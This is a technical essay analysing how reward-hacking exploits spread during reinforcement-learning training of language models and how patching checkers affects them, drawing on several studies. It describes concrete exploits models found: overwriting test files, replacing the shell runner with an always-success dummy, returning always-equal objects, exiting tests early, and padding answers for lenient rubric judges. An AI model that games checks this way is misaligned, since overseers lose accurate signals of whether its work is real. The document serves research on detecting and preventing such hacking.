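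Larger models also generalize only partly. After reinforcement learning on a varied set of hackable coding environments, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b hacked more often in several environments they had not trained on, especially other coding tasks. In some others they missed exploits, often because they tried one approach and stopped. During training, GPT-OSS 120b also got around tests that seemed to need a different exploit for each task. It replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. This kind of exploit benefits most from transfer because it works equally well across tasks.

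### When prompts move together

Transfer can make an exploit's takeovers on different prompts happen much closer together in time. In this example, the exploit starts at 1% of rollouts on 100 prompts and starts out rarer on one further prompt. All the prompts follow plain softmax policy gradient with the same reward gap, and each passes 2% of its own logit rise to every other prompt. The table shows how long the exploit takes to reach half of the rollouts on a prompt, in units of 1/c, where c is the constant from the growth laws.

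| Initial frequency on the prompt | Without transfer | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (each of the 100) | 108 | 36 |
| 0.01% (the further prompt) | 10,017 | 77 |
| 0.0001% (the further prompt) | about 1,000,000 | about 600 |

The prompt where the exploit starts at 0.01% takes over 90 times as long as those where it is common without transfer, but only about twice as long with it. A prompt's own push on a rare exploit is proportional to the exploit's frequency there, while the push from other prompts depends on how common the exploit is on them. If that outside push were constant, the delay on the rare prompt would grow with ln(1/p0), as in the replicator equation. Transfer can thus restore the logarithmic delay that plain policy gradient lacks, but only on the prompts that receive it. On the first prompt to pick up the exploit, the delay still depends on how rare the exploit is there.

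The outside push is strongest while the exploit is taking over on the common prompts. It fades as the exploit approaches 100% there, because groups in which every rollout passes produce no gradient. If the exploit's rate on another prompt is high enough by then, it takes over there soon afterwards. Otherwise, the prompt depends mostly on its own updates, which is why the prompt at 0.0001% lags so far behind the others. New prompts added to training later can revive the push.

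Transfer is also easy to miss on a prompt where the behaviour is rare. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing problems for GRPO, treats transfer as a logit shift shared by all prompts. A shared shift of 2 raises a behaviour from 50% to 88% on one prompt and from 0.01% to 0.07% on another. The behaviour has moved just as far towards a takeover on the second prompt, but a group of 16 rollouts there would almost certainly contain no examples of it.

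An exploit therefore takes over on many prompts at about the same time when it works on nearly all of them, in nearly the same words, and its starting frequencies on them are not too far apart. Overwriting the test function on a set of similar coding problems meets these conditions. When different groups of problems need different exploits, the takeovers happen one after another. Transfer is strong within a group and weak or negative between groups, so hacking starts at a different time in each group, and the average hacking rate across the run rises in stages. A single exploit can also take over in stages if the model recognizes where it works. The prompts on which it fails then do little to suppress it, but it may also transfer little to prompts where the loophole looks different.

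## Partial exploits and graded reward

Transfer from other prompts can make an exploit more likely on a prompt where no rollout has yet contained it. A reward with intermediate values can have a similar effect on a single prompt by rewarding part of an exploit. The fourth premise excludes this because it defines anything short of the complete exploit as honest work.

### A two-step exploit

Suppose an exploit takes two steps, such as finding the file that holds the tests and then overwriting it. The model takes the first step in 1% of rollouts and the second in 1% of those, so one rollout in 10,000 contains the complete exploit. Honest work never solves the problem, so every other rollout earns a reward of 0.

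If the checker rewards only the complete exploit, the exploit is a single arm with p0 = 0.0001. If the first step also earns partial credit, that step is an arm with p0 = 0.01. Once nearly every rollout contains the first step, the second step becomes an arm with p0 = 0.01 too. The delays in the table are calculated from the GRPO growth laws, in units of 1/c. The total for the two steps is the sum of their delays, which ignores any overlap between them.

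| What the checker rewards | Delay, large groups | Rise time ÷ delay | Delay, groups of 16 | Rise time ÷ delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the complete exploit | 200 | 0.053 | 2,600 | 0.0044 |
| The first step as well | 39 | 0.27 | 65 | 0.18 |

Partial credit shortens the delay about fivefold in large groups and fortyfold in groups of 16. The effect is larger in small groups because a group of 16 contains the first step about 15% of the time but the complete exploit only 0.16% of the time. The average reward would rise twice by smaller amounts instead of jumping once. The share of complete exploits would still rise only once and as fast as before, but much sooner.

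The first row probably overstates the delay, because a network may learn the two steps as separate behaviors. If it does, each complete exploit makes both steps more likely, and the delay falls by roughly half (to about 110 in large groups), even if the first step alone earns no reward.

Geneticists describe the same contrast with a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every combination of genes. If each of two mutations helps by itself, selection spreads first one and then the other. If the first mutation is harmful without the second, a valley separates the population from the fitter combination. The second mutation then has to arise in one of the few individuals that carry the first, before selection removes them. A failed attempt to rewrite the tests lies in such a valley when it earns less reward than honest work.

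### Small payments under GRPO

The table doesn't say how much partial credit the first step earns, because under GRPO the amount hardly matters. Take a group of eight rollouts in which one earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation 0.033, so the rollout with partial credit has an advantage of

(0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.033 = 2.65

It would have the same advantage if it had earned 1, because the mean and the standard deviation would both be ten times larger. Some implementations divide by 7 instead of 8 when they compute the variance, which gives an advantage of 2.47. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that, with this version, no penalty, however large, can push a rollout's advantage below −2.47 in a group of eight. By symmetry, no reward can raise it above +2.47. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts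 per group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between their rewards.

But if one of the other seven rollouts solves the problem honestly and earns 1, the group's mean rises to 0.1375. The rollout with partial credit then has an advantage of −0.11, so training makes the first step of the exploit less likely. Fewer than 2% of groups of eight contain no honest success when honest programs solve the problem 40% of the time, but 92% contain none when they solve it 1% of the time. Partial credit therefore helps an exploit mainly on problems that the model can't solve, where the exploit already faces the least competition from honest solutions.

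Partial credit can also come as a bonus on top of the reward for honest work. Suppose four of the eight rollouts pass and earn 1, and some rollouts earn an extra 0.1 for a feature unrelated to passing. The bonus shifts a rollout's advantage by only about 0.2, while passing or failing shifts it by 1 in either direction. The bonus still has an effect on average, because honest successes are equally common with and without the feature and so cancel out. But it takes about 25 rollouts with the feature to distinguish the bonus from the noise, compared with one in a group where every other rollout earns 0.

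Several analyses of training with multiple rewards describe these two regimes. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies an extra reward meant to guide an agent towards success. This reward can dominate the advantage regardless of its coefficient when every attempt in a group fails, but its contribution vanishes when other differences in reward are much larger. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance that GRPO uses to scale the total reward.

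*MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) normalize each reward separately before adding them, so that a reward with a small range still counts. *MO-GRPO* presents this as a protection against reward hacking, because ordinary GRPO gives the most weight to whichever reward varies most. But if the model can exploit the reward with the small range, separate normalization strengthens the exploit.

As Bay and Yearick explain, the Dr. GRPO variant does not divide by the standard deviation. The rollout that earned 0.1 then has an advantage of 0.0875, a tenth of what a reward of 1 would give, so the delay depends on the amount of partial credit. Let c now stand for the constant at a reward gap of 1. If the checker rewards only the complete exploit, the delay is about 10,000/c. If the first step earns 0.1, the two stages take about 1,080/c and 120/c. If it earns 0.01, the first stage alone takes 10,800/c,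 and partial credit no longer saves any time.

Removing the division also has advantages unrelated to exploits. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division makes updates especially noisy on prompts where rewards hardly vary. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved the quality and variety of answers when a learned model supplied the reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. For image generators, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests adjusting the division could also reduce the risk of reward hacking.

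### When partial credit is the exploit

Engineers add partial credit to help honest work. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot, gives the example of a program that computes a value but never prints it. A strict test gives it 0, although the mistake is easy to fix. The pilot therefore gave rewards in stages for valid syntax, running without errors and correct output.

Training can also get stuck at a stage that earns partial reward. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen 3 4B to write programs in Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward. Many programs ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and the resulting models solved fewer problems than a comparison model. In fitness-landscape terms, the model had climbed a low peak. Printing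 "0" earns more than crashing but is no closer to a solution. On hard problems, few groups contain a correct program that would put the reward for printing "0" below the group's average.

Rubrics add many more such stages. A rubric is a checklist for an open-ended task such as medical advice. A second model, the judge, checks each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares this sum with a rule that groups related criteria and rewards a group only if all its criteria hold. If the criteria hold independently, the gain from meeting one of them more often is proportional to the probability that the rest of its group hold. In the two-step example, that probability is 0.01. Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same reward whether or not the others hold.

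The paper measured the difference by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the same criteria had to be met in groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

Training on the summed reward lowered answer quality almost at once. Qwen3-4B's score on physician-written criteria that training did not use fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so nearly two-thirds of the loss came in the first sixth of training. With grouped and rewritten criteria, the score was still 50.3 at step 50 and ended at 35.3. The early drop under the sum fits a graded reward, because a model can name one more item at any time without first discovering a rare combination.

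Intermediate scores are not harmful in themselves, though. A version that gave each group of criteria one of four grades did about as well as one that gave all or nothing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage to scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results. In the same paper, merging the whole checklist into a single all-or-nothing item left about two-thirds of the GRPO groups with identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

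A lenient judge can make an all-or-nothing criterion graded again by rewarding partial answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training accepted a criterion and three stronger judges all rejected it. In 36.0% of these cases, the answer supplied only some of the things the criterion required. Most of these answers met one half of an "A and B" requirement.

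Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked how the errors changed during training. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly met according to the training judge that the stronger judges all rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

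Neither simple model describes this well. More than a third of the new credit was already wrong at the first measurement, so training did not depend on finding a rare exploit. The mix of error types also barely changed during training, whereas in the population model a type with a higher reward would have displaced the others. One explanation is that no type had a higher reward, since a wrongly accepted criterion adds its weight to the reward whatever the reason for the mistake.

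### A run with proportional test scores

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed training on a graded code reward until exploits had completely taken over. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competition problems, and the proxy reward was the fraction of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed. The test program had three loopholes. A solution could return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the test program early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The model saw only the problem statement. The gold reward, which was never used in training, was the fraction of a complete set of tests that the program passed. For comparison, Beigi and colleagues also trained with a hardened checker and with random rewards.

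They sorted programs by both scores:

| Category | Proxy tests passed | Gold tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust solution | at least 80% | at least 80% |
| Narrow solution | at least 80% | between 10% and 80% |
| Hack | at least 80% | less than 10% |
| Ordinary failure | less than 80% | any |

Robust solutions dominated at first, then narrow solutions became more common, and finally hacks took over. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The hack rate approached 0.65. It first stayed at 0.25 or more for two consecutive measurements around step 164, about 60 steps after the gold pass rate began to fall. Narrow solutions replacing robust ones therefore probably caused part of the early decline in the gold pass rate.

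The rewards don't clearly support seeing the narrow solutions as the first step in a gradual progression towards hacking. An object that always compares as equal passes every comparison at once, so a model can't approach this loophole one test at a time. A narrow solution also earns at least 0.8, which leaves a hack an advantage of at most 0.2. GRPO's normalization can make up for such a small gap when the other programs in the group all fall equally short of full reward. Proportional scoring may thus have helped the hacks more by leaving most honest programs slightly short of full reward than by rewarding partial hacks. Repeating the run with a pass/fail reward would test this.

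Beigi and colleagues were mainly interested in what the model learns before it hacks. At regular points in training, they showed it a fixed set of problems, each paired with a program, and asked whether the program solved the problem, whether a limited checker would accept it, and whether there was a specific way it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models rated each answer from 0 to 5 for how clearly it addressed the question. Scores for assessing correctness crossed a common threshold first, at about step 27, followed by scores for predicting the checker at step 47 and for reasoning about exploits at step 103, all before sustained hacking began at step 164.

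A combined score, the share of known hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4, also helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts, those with a high score hacked in 37% of rollouts 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had a low score reached only 25%. Beigi and colleagues also removed the directions in the network's internal activity corresponding to the three abilities. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a checker fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. However, narrow solutions also became rarer and ordinary failures more common.

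The order of the three abilities is weaker evidence than their link to later hacking. The steps depend on the thresholds, and a model that gets better at programming will get better at judging programs anyway. The questions might also be detecting the early rise in the exploit's logit, before the exploit is common enough to notice. But the combined score stayed high even after a later switch to gold reward had almost stopped the hacking, so it measures more than the current probability of an exploit.

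If these abilities do contribute to hacking, training can move a model gradually toward an exploit even when the reward function gives no partial reward for the exploit itself. Knowing what a checker looks for helps a model write narrow solutions, which the proxy rewards well, so training can strengthen that knowledge before any hack has earned reward. The initial frequency of hacks would then be a poor predictor of how soon they become dominant.

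### Exploits that ride along with good work

A feature of a model's outputs becomes more common if it tends to occur in rollouts that earn reward for something else. This effect, called hitchhiking, can make an exploit more common when it occurs alongside good work, just as it can make a rollout's variable names more common when they occur alongside an exploit. Many exploits can coexist with good work. For example, an answer can be correct and also praise itself. However, a program that erases the tests usually takes the place of one that solves the problem.

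The push on a feature's logit depends on the reward gap between outputs with and without it. If a judge gives a bonus for the feature, this gap is the bonus plus any difference in reward due to the quality of the answers. For the same bonus, a feature that is more common in good answers therefore gets a larger push than one that is more common in bad answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that makes this visible. One judge gives the answer a clean score against a rubric. A second judge adds a bonus, normally 0.5, if the answer contains a planted feature. The features were certain words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench), with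 one feature per run.

They placed the onset at the step where the total score had clearly pulled away from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. They also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, by dividing the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

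| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of tasks, the higher a run's odds ratio, the earlier its onset. Chance would produce this order in both sets one time in 36. Across all six runs, the rank correlation is −0.83. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with good answers when the two occur together, and that otherwise the feature has to spread without that help or even against competition.

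But hitchhiking can explain only part of the differences in timing. Suppose that 40% of answers without the feature succeed, and that success is worth 1 and failure 0. If the feature earns a bonus of 0.5, the reward gap between answers with and without it is about 0.52 at an odds ratio of 1.09 and 0.36 at 0.53. The feature with the lower odds ratio should then take about 1.4 times as long to spread, but self-praise took four times as long as the rewarded words. Most of the remaining difference may come from how common each feature was initially, which the odds ratio doesn't measure.

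Wang and colleagues also use rarity to explain the two runs in which no hacking appeared. The model adopted neither the friendly tone on instruction-following tasks nor the three-part format on medical questions, where they consider such features uncommon. The second judge rewards a feature only if it is fully present, so partial versions received no reward that could lead the model towards a feature it hardly ever produced. In these two runs, the fourth premise holds for the planted feature, and the bandit model predicts a long delay.

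The format also spread slowly where the model adopted it. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, while in the other five runs with hacking, the feature's share rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the format being harder to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%. In a bandit model, however, failing a third of the time would reduce the reward gap by only about a third, which is too little to explain such slow growth.

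Varying the size of the bonus gives a further clue. The table shows when the feature reached the given share of outputs.

| Bonus | Certain words (medical), 20% | Certain words (medical), 60% | Format (instructions), 20% | Format (instructions), 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | step 139 | step 168 | step 171 | step 311 |
| 0.5 | step 93 | step 111 | step 171 | step 311 |
| 1.0 | step 80 | step 100 | step 169 | step 312 |

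A larger bonus clearly shortened the wait for the rewarded words, but made less difference once they were common. GRPO's normalization would produce this pattern. While a feature is rare, the standard deviation comes mostly from differences in the clean score, so a larger bonus means a larger advantage. Once the feature is common, the bonus itself supplies much of the standard deviation, so its size largely cancels out of the advantage.

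The format took the same time to reach 20% whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0, which is hard to explain if the bonus drove its early growth. The format may have spread for another reason, perhaps because training on the clean score also made answers more structured. Wang and colleagues also trained a model without any bonus. Measuring how often that model used the format would show whether the format spreads without being rewarded.

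## Patching changes the reward during training

Every calculation so far has used a fixed reward rule throughout training, as the fifth premise requires. In practice, engineers who discover an exploit usually patch the checker and continue training the same model. The patch changes the reward for the exploit but not the model's parameters, so each behaviour's share of rollouts is the same immediately after the patch as before it.

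Under the replicator equation, an exploit that stops earning reward declines at once, because it now does worse than the average. Any variant the patch missed still earns full reward and grows from its current share. If the first exploit started at a share of 0.0001, it took 9.2/s steps to reach half of all rollouts. With the same reward gap, a successor with a share of 0.001 at the time of the patch needs another 6.9/s steps to reach half, and one with a share of 0.000001 needs 13.8/s. The delays vary much more under the other growth laws. The table gives the successor's delay as a multiple of the first exploit's, assuming for simplicity that the successor competes only with honest work.

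| Successor's share at the patch | Replicator | GRPO, large groups | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 1.5 | 10 | 100 |

If exploits are separate arms, the second takeover can be faster or slower than the first, depending on the successor's share at the time of the patch. The first takeover has usually changed that share.

### What the first takeover leaves behind

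Suppose the running example, in which exploits always pass and honest programs pass 40% of the time, has a second exploit. Exploit A starts at 0.0001 and exploit B at 0.000001. Engineers patch A when it outnumbers honest programs 99 to 1. A then earns nothing, while B still always passes. Time is measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| | Replicator | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
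| Time for A to reach half | 15 | 8,300 |
| Share of B at the patch | 1% | 0.001% |
| Time from the patch until B reaches half | 4.7 | about 18 million |
| Does honest work recover in between? | No, it peaks at about 3% | Yes |

Under the replicator equation, A and B earn the same reward, so they grow at the same relative rate. B rises from one rollout in a million to one in a hundred, but A is a hundred times as common and hides this growth. After the patch, B's main competitor is the disabled exploit A, which earns nothing. B's reward gap is therefore close to 1 instead of 0.6, and B takes over about three times as fast as A did.

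Under plain softmax gradient, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours, here A, increases its lead. B gains only a factor of ten during A's takeover, and it loses that gain after the patch because honest work, which is far more common than B, recovers first and takes probability away from it. When A is back at its starting share of 0.0001, after about 12,500 units of time, B is back at about one in a million. A's further decline makes B rarer still, and B needs about 18 million units to reach half, roughly 2,000 times as long as A took. That leaves much more time to find B, and for honest skill to improve until B has little or no advantage.

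Patching early can slow B down. If engineers patch A when it has reached only 10% of rollouts, B is at 0.1% under the replicator equation and still has to displace honest work, so it takes 11 units of time instead of 4.7. But a late patch can help if B earns slightly less than A, because weaker exploits become rarer the longer A dominates. If B passes 90% of the time, its share relative to A falls tenfold for every 23 units of time that A goes unpatched.

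Standing variation is the geneticists' term for the variants a population already contains when its environment changes. An insecticide may fail quickly, for example, because a few insects carried a resistance gene before anyone sprayed. Hermisson and Pennings's theory of soft sweeps covers this kind of adaptation, which doesn't have to wait for a new mutation because the useful variant already exists, possibly in many copies. A patch creates the same situation in training, except that B was already earning full reward before the patch, whereas the resistance gene usually brought no benefit before the spraying.

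Because the exploits share parameters, training on A can also raise B's probability directly, by strengthening a general tendency to look for exploits. Suppose a fifth of A's rise in logit carries over to B. A's logit rises by 13.8 before the patch, so B becomes about 16 times more common than it would otherwise be. In the softmax example, that puts B above A's starting frequency, at least until honest work recovers. But when A falls from 99% to 1% after the patch, the same coupling reduces that increase by a factor of about six. The second takeover is reliably faster only if training removes the particular exploit but not the general tendency.

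### Changing the reward in the middle of a run

Beigi and colleagues tested something close to this on their 14-billion-parameter coding model. They copied the model at about step 180, when hacks made up 40% of its rollouts and were still becoming more common. They then continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling the model about the change.

Three of the copies had two loopholes closed and one left open. Sixty steps later, hacks through the open loophole made up 61% of rollouts where that loophole was the always-equal object, 54% where it was the configuration file and 49% where it was the early exit. These hacks were 85% to 91% of all hacks in the three copies. Closing two of three known loopholes therefore brought little lasting benefit.

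Ordinary selection may be enough to explain these numbers. In the original run, the hacking rate rose from 25% at step 164 to 40% at about step 180, so its logit rose by about 0.043 per step. If each loophole accounted for a third of the hacks at the switch, the one left open started at 13% and its logit then rose at a similar rate, 0.03 to 0.04 per step. If it started at only 1%, it must have spread about twice as fast, and something beyond its own reward probably helped it. A cleaner test would train one copy of the model until exploit A took over, then switch to a checker that closes A and opens a second exploit, B, that is known to be rare. A fresh copy would train with only B open. The comparison would need to account for any difference between the copies in how often B occurs when it opens.

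Beigi and colleagues also asked each copy their questions about exploits. The copies' explanations of the loophole that was still open improved 12 to 17 steps before hacks through it became common. As in the original run, these answers gave an earlier warning than the hacking rate.

Another copy switched to gold reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and solutions that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. Over the next 60 steps, hacking fell only to 3%. The replicator equation does not predict this slow tail, because the logit fell by about 0.12 per step over the first 20 steps, and at that speed the hacking rate would have been below 0.01% after 80 steps. The softmax gradient fits better, because training rarely punishes an exploit that the model rarely samples. Rarity therefore slows the removal of an old exploit as well as the growth of a new one. Some of the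 remaining 3% may not have been exploits, since hacks are defined only by the two test scores and could include honest programs that passed weak tests by luck.

After 80 steps of gold reward, Beigi and colleagues brought back the original checker. Hacking rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps. Reaching 25% had taken 164 steps from the start of the original run, so they describe this as a 7.5-fold acceleration. Much of the difference comes from the higher starting rate, because hacks were probably far rarer than 3% when the original run began. At the original run's speed of 0.043 per step, going from 3% to 25% takes about 55 steps, or about 45 allowing for the hacking rate levelling off near 65%. By that comparison, hacking spread only two to two and a half times as fast the second time.

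Abilities the model kept from its earlier training could explain the remaining difference. Its combined score for reasoning about known hacks was 0.74 at the switch, about 0.73 under gold reward, and 0.73 after all three loopholes were closed. Gold reward may preserve these abilities because judging whether a program is correct, and what tests will check, also helps with honest programming. A simpler possibility is that the surviving hacks worked reliably on many different problems, while the first few per cent of hacks in the original run came from fewer problems and worked less often.

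Random rewards, by contrast, lowered the combined score towards 0.15, its level in honest models, within 70 steps, and only 4% to 7% of outputs looked like hacks. In a bandit model, random rewards don't push the hacking rate up or down on average, so it should have wandered around 40%. A penalty for moving away from the reference model could explain the drop, since it would be the only consistent force on the model when rewards are random. Random updates may also have damaged whatever skill the hacks required.

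These experiments support the idea that a model can stop using an exploit without losing what it learned from it. They are weaker evidence about successor exploits, because the exploit that returned after gold training was one the model had already practised.

### A patch after every iteration

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, automated the patching. Their testbed, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated environments, each built around a written set of rules. Thirty-two are based on real regulations with later amendments removed. The others contain planted loopholes, 20 in invented but realistic settings and 20 in fictional worlds.

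In each iteration, the model being trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes plans for getting the best outcome under the rules. A second language model works out each plan's outcome and scores it. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a rule against the loophole and adds that rule to the next prompt. A plan receives no reward if it breaks any of the added rules, and a plan that obeys them receives a larger reward if it also beats the best score so far.

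The standard runs lasted 10 iterations. Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration with the best score | Pass rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

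Three of the five runs reached their best score by iteration 12, but the number of distinct loopholes kept growing. The replicator model with many variants would predict much the same, because patches remove the highest-reward exploits first and their successors yield less. Liu and colleagues also report that later plans often used the same underlying mechanism as earlier ones, reworded to comply with the new rules, so many patches were narrower than the exploits they were meant to stop. A close variant of a patched exploit is the successor most likely to be common already, because training has just been reinforcing nearly the same text.

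Liu and colleagues conclude that finding and patching loopholes becomes a continuing contest, but the final pass rates suggest a less open-ended result. By the last iteration, the accumulated rules seem to have rejected nearly every plan the model wrote in four of the five environments. When no plan in a group passes, they all earn zero and training has nothing to reinforce. The rules may have blocked honest plans too, in which case the contest ended because the patches made the task impossible.

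The design also encourages the model to keep finding new loopholes, because the reward favours a plan that beats the previous record and the prompt lists what no longer works. The model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment gets much less help, since it has to discover for itself that an exploit is no longer rewarded.

It is unclear how much the search depended on what the model had learned from earlier exploits. Liu and colleagues measured the share of known repairs for which the model found a matching loophole. On the real regulations, the share was 61% with reinforcement learning and 43% when the same model saw the growing list of patches but its parameters stayed fixed. The difference was much smaller in the environments with planted loopholes: 52% against 46% in the realistic settings, and 52% against 51% in the fictional ones.

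Another experiment wiped the trained weights every three steps in three of the environments. If the model relied on a tendency that builds up over training, this should have hurt the search badly. But the share of known repairs it matched fell only from 70% to 67%, or about one repair out of 30. The list of patches in the prompt survived each reset and may have carried much of the useful information.

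The best evidence for a general tendency is transfer between sets of environments. Models trained only on the real regulations matched more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the environments containing them. The best of these models led by more than 15 percentage points in both sets, but Liu and colleagues chose it from several checkpoints, so the figure probably overstates the typical advantage. Even so, practice on one collection of loopholes seems to have helped the models with others they had never seen.

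Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed the share of known repairs that the model matched. In the bandit model, a penalty should have this effect if it reduces the reward gap but still leaves the exploit with the higher reward.

### Repairs that remove most of the loopholes

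Patching works much better when it closes many loopholes at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on its ordinary tasks and on a hardened version that restricted which files the model could read, protected the files used for scoring, checked each intermediate step and randomized intermediate outputs. The average exploit rate was 6.5% on the ordinary tasks and 0.8% on the hardened version, while the task completion rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Protecting the scoring files was the most effective single measure, but it removed only 41.5% of exploits, compared with 87.7% for all the measures together.

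The test used finished models whose parameters did not change, so it shows how much hacking the repairs stop immediately, but not whether other exploits would spread during further training. In the growth laws, the remaining 0.8% is the standing variation from which a later training run would begin. If those exploits behaved as one arm with the same reward gap as before, hardening would make the takeover about 1.8 times slower under the replicator equation and about 7 times slower under plain softmax gradient. A repair that looks nearly complete in finished models may therefore only moderately delay hacking in training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* predicts diminishing returns from hardening as models get better at finding subtle exploits, unless evaluators keep improving their defences.

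One way around this problem is to look for successor exploits before training starts. Zhong and colleagues automated the search with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass a task's check without doing the task, a fixer patches the check, and a solver confirms that an honest solution still passes. The hacker then attacks the patched check, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds. The hacker can read the check's code, which helps it find exploits that might otherwise not appear until a stronger model found them.

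The results depended heavily on the benchmark. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after hardening. Gemini 3 Flash did the hardening, and the attackers were models stronger than it.

| Benchmark | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |
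| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 39% | 17% |

The 100 KernelBench tasks that Zhong and colleagues hardened all use the same checker, so a patch found on one task can protect the rest. The fixers shared their patches, and the final checker for one task consisted entirely of code that fixers had written for other tasks. Terminal Bench tasks have more varied checks, and a fix for one often doesn't help with another. A shared checker lets an exploit earn reward on every task, which is when transfer spreads it fastest, but it also lets a single repair remove that reward everywhere.

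The solver also matters for the growth laws, because a patch that rejects honest solutions lowers the reward for honest work and widens the reward gap in favor of any remaining exploit. On KernelBench, the loop used a reference solution instead of a solver, and a fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the real exploits. The loop did not detect the mistake because the reference solution did not load code that way.

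Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes similar screening in a large commercial training run, with about 25,000 rollouts per step. In repository-repair tasks, a common exploit was to find the published fix for a bug instead of working out a repair. Xiaomi removed leftover files and later project history that could reveal the answer, and restricted network access. A dedicated hacking agent then searched the environments and found many exploits that had not come up in earlier training. Engineers repeatedly patched the exploits and reran the agent until it found none that worked in any environment.

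An agent told to cheat can find exploits that ordinary training would take a long time to reach. Suppose the model uses an exploit once in a million rollouts when it is trying to do the task, but once in ten when told to cheat. At 25,000 rollouts per step, training would produce the exploit about once every 40 steps, while the agent would need about ten attempts. Patching the exploits the agent finds removes these variants while they are still too rare for selection to act on them.

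Xiaomi also checked rollouts during training and gave confirmed hacks in coding tasks a reward of zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the runs for both models in the series. An exploit at 2% with full reward would normally spread, so this is a good result. But several defences were active at once, so it doesn't show which mattered. The runs were also short. The published timeline covers 30 steps, whereas Beigi and colleagues' model, under different settings, took 164 steps to reach sustained hacking. Penalizing detected hacks also changes which variants training selects, because undetected ones keep their reward.

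### When loopholes appear faster than repairs

All these repairs depend on engineers keeping up with the environments they use for training. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), a Spanish-language account of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was creating training environments in spring 2026 faster than its tools could review them. Warnings that needed human attention piled up, and configuration errors grew faster than staff could fix them. In April, the company stopped changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt much of its review process.

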